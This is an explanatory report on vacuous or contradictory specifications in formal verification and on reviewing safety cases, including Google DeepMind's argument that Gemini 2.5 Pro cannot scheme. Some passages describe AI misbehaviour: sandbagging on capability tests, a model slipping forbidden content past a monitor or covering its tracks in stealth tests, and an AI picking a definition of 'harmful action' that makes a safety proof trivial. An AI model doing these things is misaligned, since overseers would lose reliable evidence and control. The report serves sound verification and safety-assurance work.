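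Other properties are vacuous whatever the system does, so engineers can find them before anyone has described the system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a requirement that, within ten seconds, a vehicle either exceeds a speed of 100 or begins a further ten-second period in which it exceeds 80. The first condition is redundant, because any vehicle that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80. But a program that treats "above 100" and "above 80" as unrelated symbols can't detect the redundancy. As with "safe" and "hazardous", someone has to supply the connection, here by splitting the speeds into "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100".

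*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that properties can also fail vacuously. Suppose the property is "the log is always on, and the agent is halted after every alarm", but the log is off when the system starts. The property fails even if the agent is halted after every alarm, so improving the halting mechanism would not fix the failure.

### Empty input regions in neural network verification

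Neural network verifiers test a trained network on a whole set of inputs at once. As *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains, a query consists of a network N, constraints P on its input and constraints Q on its output. Q usually describes an output that nobody wants, and the verifier looks for an input x that produces it:

P(x) and Q(N(x))

A neural network verifier searches for an input x that satisfies the precondition P and leads to a specified bad output. If it finds one, it returns x as a counterexample. Engineers hope for the answer "unsatisfiable", which means that no permitted input leads to the bad output. But if no input satisfies P, the answer is also "unsatisfiable", whatever the network does.

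*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes a typical application, ACAS Xu, in which a network recommends manoeuvres to an aircraft based on the position and heading of an intruder. Suppose engineers want to prove that the network never advises "no turn" when an intruder is between 1,500 feet and 1,000 metres (about 3,280 feet) away. If they enter both numbers without converting the units, the distance must be at least 1,500 and at most 1,000, which no distance can satisfy. The verifier will then certify that the network never advises "no turn" and, in a separate query, that it never advises anything else.

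Checking a formal proof of the answer wouldn't expose the mistake. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that justifies "unsatisfiable" with a proof that others can check. Its algorithm gives this answer when it finds a variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound, even if both bounds were in the query from the start. The proof would be correct, since the constraints are contradictory. But it would use none of the equations that describe the network, which is a warning sign, as it is when a safety proof cites no test results.

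Engineers can avoid this by first running the query without Q, to see whether any input satisfies P. This is usually much faster than the verification itself, because it doesn't involve the network and most verifiers accept only linear constraints on the input. They should also check Q by itself, since no output can satisfy a Q that requires a score above 10 if the scale stops at 10. A coverage check can test the whole query by replacing the network with one that always gives the bad output. If the verifier still returns "unsatisfiable", the fault is in the query.

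Empty input regions are mainly a risk when people write the constraints by hand. In a common test for image classifiers, the region is every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. This region contains the photograph itself, so it is empty only if someone enters the bounds incorrectly. Even a hand-written region that isn't empty may contain only impossible situations, such as an intruder flying faster than any aircraft can, so engineers should ask for a realistic witness here too.

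## Detecting empty proofs in program verifiers and proof assistants

Program verifiers can also produce empty proofs about ordinary code. A programmer writes a function's preconditions, which its input must meet, and its postconditions, which its result must meet. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the postconditions for every input that meets the preconditions. Like a neural network verifier, it usually uses a solver to search for an input that meets the preconditions but gives a result that breaks the postconditions. If no such input exists, the verifier accepts the code.

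Suppose the control software around an AI agent includes a function that takes a suspicion score x and returns a delay d, in seconds, before the agent may act again:

```
function delay(x) returns d
  requires x > 5
  requires x < 3
  ensures  d > 10
```

The upper limit should have been 30, but someone left out the zero. No number is both above 5 and below 3, so the solver finds no failure whatever the function does. The verifier would accept code that returns a delay of 60 seconds or code that always returns zero.

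Verifiers offer some protection against this mistake because they also check calls. Before accepting a call to `delay`, the verifier must prove that the score passed in is both above 5 and below 3, which it can't do unless the caller's own assumptions conflict. Verifying a caller therefore exposes the mistake. But programmers often verify only part of a system, and an unverified caller could pass in a score of 20 and get a delay of zero.

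A wrongly specified library function can do more damage, because the contradiction spreads to the code that calls it. At each call, the verifier assumes the function's postconditions without examining its code, which may be in another language or not yet exist. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function called `Find` searches a list between two positions, and its postcondition requires the returned position to be strictly between them. The caller passes in positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. After that call, the verifier is assuming something impossible, so it accepts the claim that an item in a list containing only 42 and 43 equals 45. A reviewer who checked `Find` by itself could miss the mistake, because a function can satisfy this postcondition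 when the positions are further apart and the item lies between them.

### Can any run reach the end?

The most direct check removes the claim under test and tests whether any run that satisfies the assumptions can reach the end of the code. The company Certora offers this check in its Prover, which verifies smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain). Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)* explains that the Prover removes all the assertions from a rule (a property together with its assumptions) and tests whether a run can reach the end. No run of `delay` can reach the end, so an equivalent rule would get a warning.

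The check can also find contradictions that nobody wrote down as assumptions. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a rule that deposits money, transfers it and claims that the recipient then has a positive balance. The rule uses the same transaction details for both calls, including the amount of currency attached. But `deposit` fails if that amount is zero, and `transfer` fails if it isn't, so every run fails before it reaches the claim. Both functions may be correct, and the rule's two explicit assumptions are harmless.

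Certora's *Vacuity* warns that the Prover marks empty rules as verified by default. Users have to switch on the check for empty rules, so a reviewer who sees "verified" in a report needs to know which options the developer used.

A related check, called smoke testing, inserts the claim "false" at several points in the code. If the verifier proves the claim at one of these points, either the assumptions conflict there or no run reaches it. The check uses several points because a contradiction may affect only one branch. For example, if a program makes the faulty call to `Find` only for short lists, runs with longer lists still reach the end, so a check only at the end would miss the contradiction.

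Smoke testing needs an extra proof attempt for each point it checks. On a private project with about 11,000 proof goals, Tomb and Joshi found that verification took about 11,000 seconds with smoke testing and 8,400 with their proposed alternative. Smoke testing also produced 2,897 warnings, which they considered too many for developers to sort through, while their method produced 78. The comparison covers only one project because the smoke-testing tool failed on many of the others, so another tool might do better.

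Smoke testing raises false alarms when programmers include unreachable code on purpose, such as a branch that handles an error they have proved impossible. It also misses contradictions that the solver can't find in time, so, unlike a witness, a failed attempt to prove "false" is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent. Dafny has an experimental command that tests whether each block of code is reachable. According to its manual, the command may report a reachable block as dead if the solver runs out of time, and may miss a dead block if the solver can't prove that it's dead.

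### Which facts did the proof use?

When a solver finds that no failure exists, its unsatisfiable core shows which facts the proof used. For the version of `delay` that always returns zero, the solver receives four facts:

- x > 5
- x < 3
- d = 0
- d ≤ 10 (the denial of the goal)

The two preconditions already conflict, so the core may contain nothing else. The solver then hasn't used the goal or the code. Dafny's developers explain that a legitimate proof has to use its goal, so Dafny can warn about any goal missing from the core. Programmers have to switch on this warning too.

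The core can also reveal assumptions and code that no proof uses. Those assumptions are unnecessary, and that code is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification. Tomb and Joshi illustrate both with a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. Dafny proves only that the program never looks outside the list. That proof doesn't need the list to be sorted, and it would still work if the program returned the wrong position. A safety case that cited a "verified binary search" could therefore be relying on the program to return the right position when nobody had proved that it does.

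Dafny can miss a contradiction because the solver looks for any conflict among the facts, and the conflict it finds may involve the goal. Suppose `delay` returns 2x instead of zero. The facts are now:

- x > 5
- x < 3
- d = 2x
- d ≤ 10 (the denial of the goal)

The preconditions still contradict each other, so no input meets both. But x > 5 also implies that d is above 10, which contradicts the denial of the goal. If the solver finds this conflict first, the core includes the goal and Dafny doesn't warn about contradictory assumptions. If the programmer has turned on warnings about unnecessary assumptions, Dafny may report x < 3 as unnecessary, which would be a useful clue.

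The core need not be minimal, so it may also include the goal unnecessarily. Tomb and Joshi say they haven't seen this cause problems, but they haven't measured how often it happens. Running the solver again without the goal would resolve both difficulties, as long as the solver reaches an answer, but that amounts to smoke testing and requires the same extra runs.

In Tomb and Joshi's tests on four collections of Dafny code, tracking the facts increased total verification time by 20% to 73%. The median time per proof changed by only −4% to +6%, because a few hard proofs account for much of the total. Tracking also made verification less reliable. When they repeatedly verified two of the collections with small random changes to the solver's input, tracking increased the number of failures from 18 to 85 in one and from 13 to 42 in the other. A team whose proofs already fail unpredictably may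 find the check hard to adopt.

Legitimate proofs by contradiction set off false alarms. To prove that a queue never overflows, for example, a programmer can suppose that it has overflowed and derive a contradiction. The assumptions then conflict on purpose, and the goal is "false". Dafny's *Releases* describes a `{:contradiction}` attribute that programmers can attach to such an assertion to silence the warning. The attribute would also silence a warning about an accidental contradiction, so reviewers should read every assertion that carries it.

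Across the four collections, Tomb and Joshi traced 168 warnings to contradictory assumptions or unreachable cases, and 31 of these were deliberate proofs by contradiction. Another 69, all in one collection, came from an inconsistency in Dafny's background axioms, the facts about programs that it supplies to the solver with every query. Reading the specifications would not have revealed this inconsistency because it wasn't in them. Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

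### Would the proof work for any goal?

Lean is a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Because of explosion, the kernel accepts proofs of anything from contradictory hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) looks for such proofs by replacing the goal with an opaque statement, a symbol about which Lean has no information, and compiling the proof again. An ordinary argument for the original goal can't prove the opaque statement, so if the proof still compiles, the hypotheses most likely conflict.

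Suppose someone turns the `delay` example into a Lean theorem with the hypotheses x > 5, x < 3 and d = 2x, and the conclusion d > 10. A proof that uses the conflict between the first two hypotheses works for any conclusion, so the check flags it. But a proof that doubles both sides of x > 5 stops working when the conclusion changes, so it passes even though the hypotheses are still contradictory. The method has the same weakness as Dafny's because it tests only one proof. A reviewer can compensate by also asking for a proof that some x and d satisfy all the hypotheses.

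Goal replacement works better on proofs by contradiction. Such a proof assumes that its conclusion is false and derives a contradiction from that assumption. When the conclusion is replaced by an opaque symbol, assuming it false is no help, so the proof usually breaks, as it should. A lemma meant to show that two hypotheses conflict could still cause a false alarm, because its proof may end with a step that would prove any goal.

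The method takes one more compilation, but it needs a finished proof. For two collections of theorems without proofs, Mei and Douglas could run only a simpler part of their vacuity check, which flags theorems that Lean's most basic proof methods can prove. It flagged 27 theorems, of which 13 were false alarms. In a third collection, of 617 statements from research projects, the full vacuity check flagged 12, of which 8 were false alarms. They deliberately made the check strict, and they suggest that many false alarms are routine proofs or statements that are true by definition. They don't report separate counts for goal replacement and the simpler part, so the false alarm rate of goal replacement alone is unclear. But goal replacement did catch contradictory hypotheses in a theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, which every AI judge in their comparison had accepted.

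### What the proof takes on trust

A proof may also rest on statements outside the theorem. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. Lean's reference manual names three standard axioms that reviewers can expect to see. An entry called `sorryAx` means that the proof, or something it relies on, contains an unfinished step. This can surprise people because Lean's editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even if it uses an earlier, incomplete one. Other entries may record calculations that compiled code did outside the kernel, or axioms the author added.

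The list doesn't include a theorem's hypotheses because they are part of its statement. The `delay` theorem could therefore pass this audit without proving anything about a real score.

Dafny's `audit` command reports assumptions in a program, such as unproved lemmas, `assume` statements and code the verifier skipped. It also lists functions in other languages whose postconditions Dafny assumes, and the manual recommends testing these. The command, which is still under development, would flag `Find` for a reviewer. But its list of reportable items doesn't include Dafny's background axioms, where Tomb and Joshi found the inconsistency.

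Verus, which verifies Rust programs, also relies on axioms for some standard types, such as sequences and maps. According to its guide, these axioms may be incomplete. Incompleteness is less serious than inconsistency, because a missing axiom can prevent Verus from proving a true statement but can't make it accept a false one.

Proofs from AI systems need further precautions because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code, which could compromise the reviewer's computer or change how Lean interprets the theorem. Lean's manual therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends a tool called Comparator. The reviewer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then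 confirms that the proof establishes the same theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's checks. It can also run a second, independently written checker, so that a bug in one is less likely to let an invalid proof through.

Comparator takes the reviewer's theorem statement as given, so if the reviewer copies the contradictory preconditions of `delay` into the trusted file, Comparator will accept a proof that relies on them. It also can't check whether the prover has filled in a missing definition as the reviewer intended. In the documentation's example, the prover is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a statement and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended statement is "true" or "false", but the prover can use the hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. An AI system that could choose its own definition of "harmful action" could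 likewise pick one that makes a safety proof trivial.

### Reviewing a machine-checked proof

A reviewer who receives a machine-checked proof as evidence for a safety case could work through these steps in order:

1. Write down the theorem that the safety case needs before looking at the submitted version. If the proof is in Lean and comes from an AI system or another untrusted source, run Comparator before compiling any of the submitted files, since compiling them could tamper with the trusted theorem.
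2. Read every definition that the theorem uses, especially any that the proof's author supplied.
3. Ask for a realistic witness that meets all the preconditions or hypotheses. For `delay`, this exposes the mistake without any software.
4. List what the proof takes on trust, using `#print axioms`, `dafny audit` or an equivalent, and ask for evidence for each unexpected entry. For every assumed library function, check that some result could satisfy its postconditions with the arguments that the program actually passes in.
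5. Run the verification again with the warnings for contradictions and unnecessary assumptions turned on. For a Lean proof, replace the goal and recompile, in the same sandbox if the source is untrusted. Record any timeout as unchecked.
6. Try to prove "false" after each call to an assumed function and in each branch that the safety case relies on.
7. Read every warning, and every assertion for which someone has turned the warning off.
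8. Break the code on purpose, for example by making `delay` return zero, and confirm that the proof now fails.
9. Confirm that the developer is running the same code that the verifier checked, and that unverified callers respect its preconditions. A check at run time can reject a score outside the permitted range, and with the original typing mistake it would have rejected every score on the first day.

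## How often AI-written specifications and proofs turn out empty

Language models now write specifications, code and proofs, and a safety case may cite the results as evidence. A developer might ask a model for a verified version of the `delay` function, then cite the verifier's approval to show that a suspicious agent has to wait. The verifier only checks that the code meets the specification, so someone has to read the specification to know whether it requires the wait.

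Suppose the requirement is that a score above 5 leads to a delay of more than 10 seconds. Four kinds of faulty specification would let a verifier accept code that breaks this rule:

| Fault | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | There is no postcondition | Look for one |
| Weak | The delay is never negative | Test whether the postcondition rejects wrong results |
| Contradictory | The score is above 5 and below 3 | Ask for a witness |
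| Unfaithful | A score below 5 leads to a delay of more than 10 seconds | Compare the specification with the original requirement |

A weak specification is also unfaithful in a broad sense, but it requires too little, while the example in the last row requires something different.

### Proofs without a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a procedure that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025. In this procedure, a model writes a program in Dafny and revises it if Dafny rejects it, and software then translates it into Python. The researchers ran ten attempts at each exercise in three collections of programming exercises. They measured success at three levels: whether Dafny accepted the program, whether the program had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to something defined in a separate specification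 file.

| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved some things about them, such as that they terminate, but not that they return the right answer.

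The last column is weaker evidence of emptiness than the paper's title suggests, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful even if it refers to no separate file. A postcondition that refers to a definition is still empty if that definition is true of every result. The share of programs with no postcondition is therefore more informative than the 1.9%.

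The prompt also encouraged the model to omit postconditions. Its worked example has none, only a list of expected test results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. The model's programs followed the same pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting a single acceptance rate, not Li's procedure. They tested only one model and did not vary the prompt, so the results can't show how often models omit postconditions when asked for them. Their own system, VCG, does ask for a separate specification, but an early audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted never referred to that specification. They caution that this estimate needs checking against the original records.

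On HumanEval, 94.2% of the programs without postconditions passed the tests, compared with 80.2% of those with one. The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder exercises, so this gap doesn't show that they make code worse. A developer who uses a program without a postcondition should cite the tests as evidence that it returns the right results, because the proof doesn't cover that.

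### Weak and unfaithful specifications

VCG now rejects any component whose postconditions never refer to the separate specification, but a component can pass this check even if the specification is poor. For example, the postcondition of `delay` could refer to a definition called `SafeDelay` that accepts every delay of zero or more, and a function that always returned zero would pass.

To see whether such gaps matter, Vempaty and colleagues took programs in which every component had passed both Dafny and this rule, translated them into Rust, and ran hidden tests. On the MBPP-Rust benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%). On a set of problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). Some failures could come from the translation, the testing software or mistakes in the tests, so these rates don't measure faulty specifications directly.

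Hidden tests can also miss a faulty specification, because a correct program satisfies even a weak specification. A method called Post2Exe tests the specification itself by turning the postcondition into a small program and checking that it accepts results known to be right and rejects results known to be wrong. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed Post2Exe together with three related checks, one of which compares preconditions. The paper doesn't break down the failures by check, but the result suggests that many correct programs came with specifications that would have allowed incorrect ones.

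Reading specifications by hand gives a more direct estimate. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications, many of them machine-translated from another programming language, and asked for code with a proof. They inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Both figures are rough because there were about 25 combinations, so the sample can't have contained many more than 125 outputs. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models often gave a trivial solution, which Bursuc and colleagues regard as a correct response to the task as written.

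In a larger study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined the contracts (preconditions and postconditions) that models produced when preparing C programs for the VeriFast verifier. They gave three models 303 functions, with each function's intended behaviour described in three ways. Of the 2,727 resulting contracts, 87% were equivalent to the intended behaviour, 5% were stronger, 4% were weaker and 3% differed in other ways.

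Weaker contracts were much more common when the models worked from English descriptions (114 of 909, or 12.5%) than from formal ones (2 of 1,818). The rate for English is more relevant to safety cases, whose requirements usually begin in English, but it is less certain because the reviewers often disagreed about what the ambiguous descriptions required. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, are also much less capable than current ones. VeriFast verified only 31.4% of all the outputs, so some of the weaker contracts may not have passed verification.

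The specifications that researchers use to mark AI answers can be faulty too. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, found an example in a benchmark called CLEVER. The specification is for a function that calculates a triangle's area from its base a and height h:

a = 0 → (result = 0 and (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h))

The requirement on the height should apply when the base, a, isn't zero. But the outer brackets put it under the condition a = 0, so it never applies. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the specification accepts an area of 999. A vacuity check would expose the mistake, because replacing "2 × result / a = h" with "false" doesn't change what the specification accepts.

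### AI judges of formal statements

No verifier can compare a specification with an English requirement, so developers often ask another language model to do it. Mei and Douglas tested such judges on three collections of English statements paired with Lean versions, each labeled as correct or incorrect. One collection contains 471 statements about special functions, such as the gamma function, and comes largely from their project to translate a standard reference work into Lean. The other two contain 367 undergraduate problems from ProofNet and 351 graduate-level problems from Beyond Compilation.

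Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of the statements a method accepts that are labelled incorrect:

| Method | Special functions | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas's combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| LeanScorer (GPT-5.5 judges each part separately) | 10.8% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |

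These rates depend on the share of statements that were incorrect, which was 61% in the special-function collection. The share of incorrect statements that each judge accepted can be applied more easily to other settings. In that collection, GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of the 289 incorrect statements (about 10%), and Opus 4.6 accepted 72 (about 25%).

The combined method uses GPT-5.5 as one of its checks and rejects any statement that fails one of them, so it should catch more errors than GPT-5.5 alone. It also raises more false alarms, rejecting 45.1% of the correct special-function statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favours the combined method because the project's own numerical or vacuity checks had already found 76 of the 289 incorrect statements. The labels for Beyond Compilation came from another AI judge, GPT-5.2, so agreeing with them doesn't prove accuracy.

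The combined method includes a numerical check that evaluates a statement at sample points. Only four of its 173 flags on three outside collections (ProofNet, Beyond Compilation and RLM25) were false alarms. The check can also catch a false claim that has been translated faithfully. One theorem in Beyond Compilation implies that some constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small positive z, which is false because z² shrinks faster than z. The AI judges accepted the Lean version because it matches the English. In a safety case, the equivalent error would be a mistaken requirement that was formalised correctly.

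Another way to improve an AI judge is to hide the requirement from the model that reads the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. A model that has just read "sort a list" may expect the specification to describe sorting and overlook what is missing. For instance, a postcondition that only requires the output to be in increasing order allows a program to return an empty list every time.

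Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. The pairs include 182 faulty Dafny contracts, all with code that Dafny accepts. In about a third of all the pairs, the team reworded the specifications without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. On the Dafny contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.0% when it saw both texts at once, 88.9% when it also received a list of harmless rewordings and common errors, and 93.1% as the second model in claimcheck.

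In tests with other judges, which also saw the original specification, the benefit depended on the judge's ability. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6% on the Dafny contracts with the list alone and 95.3% with claimcheck. In an earlier comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which Amster and colleagues cite, showing the judge both texts even worked better. Blind translation therefore seems most useful with weaker judges. All these scores are for short contracts and single theorems with planted errors, and accuracy may be lower on long specifications.

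### A contradiction that every AI judge accepted

An AI judge can accept a contradictory theorem because each hypothesis looks reasonable. The clearest example in Mei and Douglas's study concerns the Fresnel integral, a function that appears in the physics of light:

C(z) = ∫₀ᶻ cos(πt²/2) dt

Here z = x + iy is a complex number, which can be pictured as a point with coordinates (x, y). The theorem concerns the zeros of C, meaning the points where C(z) = 0, in the quarter of the plane where x and y are both positive. There are infinitely many, and the reference work lists them in order of increasing absolute value, or distance from the origin. It gives approximate positions for the zeros far along the list:

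xₙ ≈ λ and yₙ ≈ α / (2λ), where λ = √(4n − 1) and α = (2/π) ln(πλ)

The Lean version made four assumptions about a list of points z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on:

- Every point on the list is a zero of C.
- Every point has positive x and y.
- The x-coordinates are strictly increasing.
- Every zero with positive x and y is on the list.

The third assumption was the mistake, since the reference work orders the zeros by absolute value. The contradiction takes four steps to find:

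1. As n grows, yₙ approaches zero. For n = 100, the formulas put a zero near (19.97, 0.07).
2. The zeros are symmetric about the diagonal line x = y, so swapping the coordinates of one zero gives another. There must also be a zero near (0.07, 19.97).
3. Zeros therefore exist with positive x-coordinates as small as anyone likes.
4. The first point on the list must have the smallest x-coordinate of all, because the list is complete and its x-coordinates increase. But step 3 always supplies a zero with a smaller one.

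No list satisfies all four assumptions, so the theorem's conclusion about distant zeros followed from the contradiction, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, LeanScorer, a trained scoring model called FormalAlign, and the back-translation check, which works much like claimcheck, all accepted the statement as a correct translation. A judge could have rejected the translation without finding the contradiction, because the original orders the zeros by absolute value and the Lean version orders them by x-coordinate.

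Changing the third assumption to "the absolute values are strictly increasing" would not repair the theorem. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a complete list of zeros could not satisfy the new assumption either. The author would also have to restrict the list to one side of the diagonal. Anyone who made the obvious correction would therefore need to rerun the consistency check.

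In the comparison, only the vacuity check, which replaces the theorem's goal and compiles the proof again, caught the contradiction. But Mei and Douglas developed the check in response to a review of the proof that had already exposed the problem, so this was not an independent test. The result shows that the check can catch this kind of error, but not how many others it would catch.

The vacuity check did worse in other tests. Mei and Douglas planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements. GPT-5.5 rejected all 20 and Opus 4.6 rejected 19, while the vacuity check caught none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs for it to test. The models may also have had an easier task, since they could reject a statement for containing a condition that the original lacked, without detecting that the condition was impossible. On the three outside collections, 21 of the vacuity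 check's 39 flags were false alarms. The check is still worth running because it needs no calls to a language model and someone can review 39 flags by hand.

None of these studies measured how often AI-written specifications contradict themselves. Nair and colleagues show how the usual tests could miss such contradictions. They wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every right result and rejected every wrong one in their tests, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. This specification would get a perfect score if only the postcondition were tested, so they propose separately scoring the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts.

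They haven't yet applied that score to specifications written by models. When they ran the ordinary tests on 756 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, 469 didn't pass, but 357 of those hit errors in the testing software. A developer can still apply the idea to a single function by listing some inputs it must handle and checking that the precondition allows each one.

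## Auditing a safety case written in ordinary language

Most safety cases consist of prose and diagrams, so people look for faults by reading them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three public safety cases this way. The cases covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, unified air traffic control for European airspace, and a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers read each argument separately and marked reasoning that seemed faulty, then agreed on which of the marked passages were fallacies. Graydon later cited their fallacy counts.

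Two readers found 29 fallacies in the aircraft separation case, 14 in the airspace case and 2 in the waste case. The separation and airspace cases were preliminary versions, and only one reader found any fallacies in the waste case. Judging by the tallies, both readers flagged the same passage only 8 times out of 45. Some of the disagreement arose because one faulty inference appeared 15 times in the separation case and one reader stopped marking it after the first few. If that inference is counted once, the readers still agreed on only 5 of 31 fallacies.

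Rushby concluded from the study that human review of safety arguments is not particularly reliable. Two readers are too few to establish how unreliable it is, and Greenwell and colleagues used two to collect more fallacies, not to measure agreement. But the result is a good reason to have at least two people read a case separately.

Many of the fallacies were simple. In the separation case, four premises supported the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of them concerned validity, and the other three were that various parts of the training had been specified. Both readers noticed that the airspace case contained an argument that each region was safe but did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region.

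Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for engineers without training in logic. The list covers circular arguments, ambiguity and ignored counter-evidence, but not contradictory premises. They left out formal fallacies because they considered them unlikely in safety arguments, given that software can check purely deductive arguments. A reviewer who uses the list as a checklist therefore gets no reminder to compare the assumptions in different sections.

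### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The case covers the company's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and depends on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances, such as how the developer runs and monitors it.

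The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. This model lacks at least one of them.

It concludes that the model could not cause severe harm. With H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for awareness, the form is:

H → (S and A)
not-S or not-A
therefore not-H

This argument is valid. If H were true, the model would have both abilities by the first premise, but by the second it lacks at least one, so H must be false. The premises are also consistent, because both are true of a weak model that has neither ability and cannot cause severe harm.

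DeepMind supported the first premise mainly by comparing AI systems to employees. It claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, and that AI systems would face oversight at least as strong. It cited expert consensus to support the part of the premise about situational awareness. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

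The second premise is true if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong, so the assessor can be 99% sure of the premise. But if a single cause would make both judgements wrong, the assessor's confidence could be as low as 90%. One such cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests.

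### How outsiders reviewed the case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes an audit of this case by six people. Each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total by their estimate. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to devise, so their favourable verdict on the method is not independent. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

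The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its purpose and scope, described the system it seemed to cover, and checked its structure against the rules of CAE notation. Two reviewers each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. Others weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

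The team's combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the eventual findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more at that stage. A team with only a few days might therefore learn a lot by having several experienced people read a case separately.

The appendix on logical validity lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named. Most of them challenge a premise, not an inference. For example, one is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because its prompt might contain the information it needs. If this is right, the first premise is false, but the argument is still valid. An invalid step needs another premise or a weaker conclusion, whereas a false premise has to be replaced or made true by changing the system.

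The reviewers' proposed repair is to show that the model lacks both abilities. The first premise then only has to say that severe harm requires at least one of them:

H → (S or A)
not-S and not-A
therefore not-H

This form is also valid. It relies less on the theory about how harm happens and more on the tests. The argument doesn't help if a model could cause severe harm with neither ability.

The reviewers found three structural faults: undefined terms, missing side claims, and evidence attached directly to claims with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues also found the last of these in the cyber template. An argument can break a notation's rules and still be valid, but a missing side claim usually means an assumption is unstated, so nobody can check whether it conflicts with the others.

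The test results were also weaker evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, one that required the model to cover its tracks and one that required it to get forbidden content past an automatic monitor. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at these tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. They did not publish numerical scores for these judgments because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

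### Words that change meaning

According to DeepMind's diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text repeatedly narrows this to severe harm through scheming, and its abstract says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. These differences in scope and certainty affect whether the argument works.

If "severe harm" means harm through scheming, the first premise is plausible, because a schemer has to avoid detection. But then the conclusion rules out only harm through scheming, and the broader claim in the diagram doesn't follow, since a model could also cause severe harm by mistake. If "severe harm" means any severe harm, the argument is valid, but its first premise implies that even an accident requires top human-level stealth. A reader who takes the phrase narrowly in the premise and broadly in the conclusion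 won't notice either problem.

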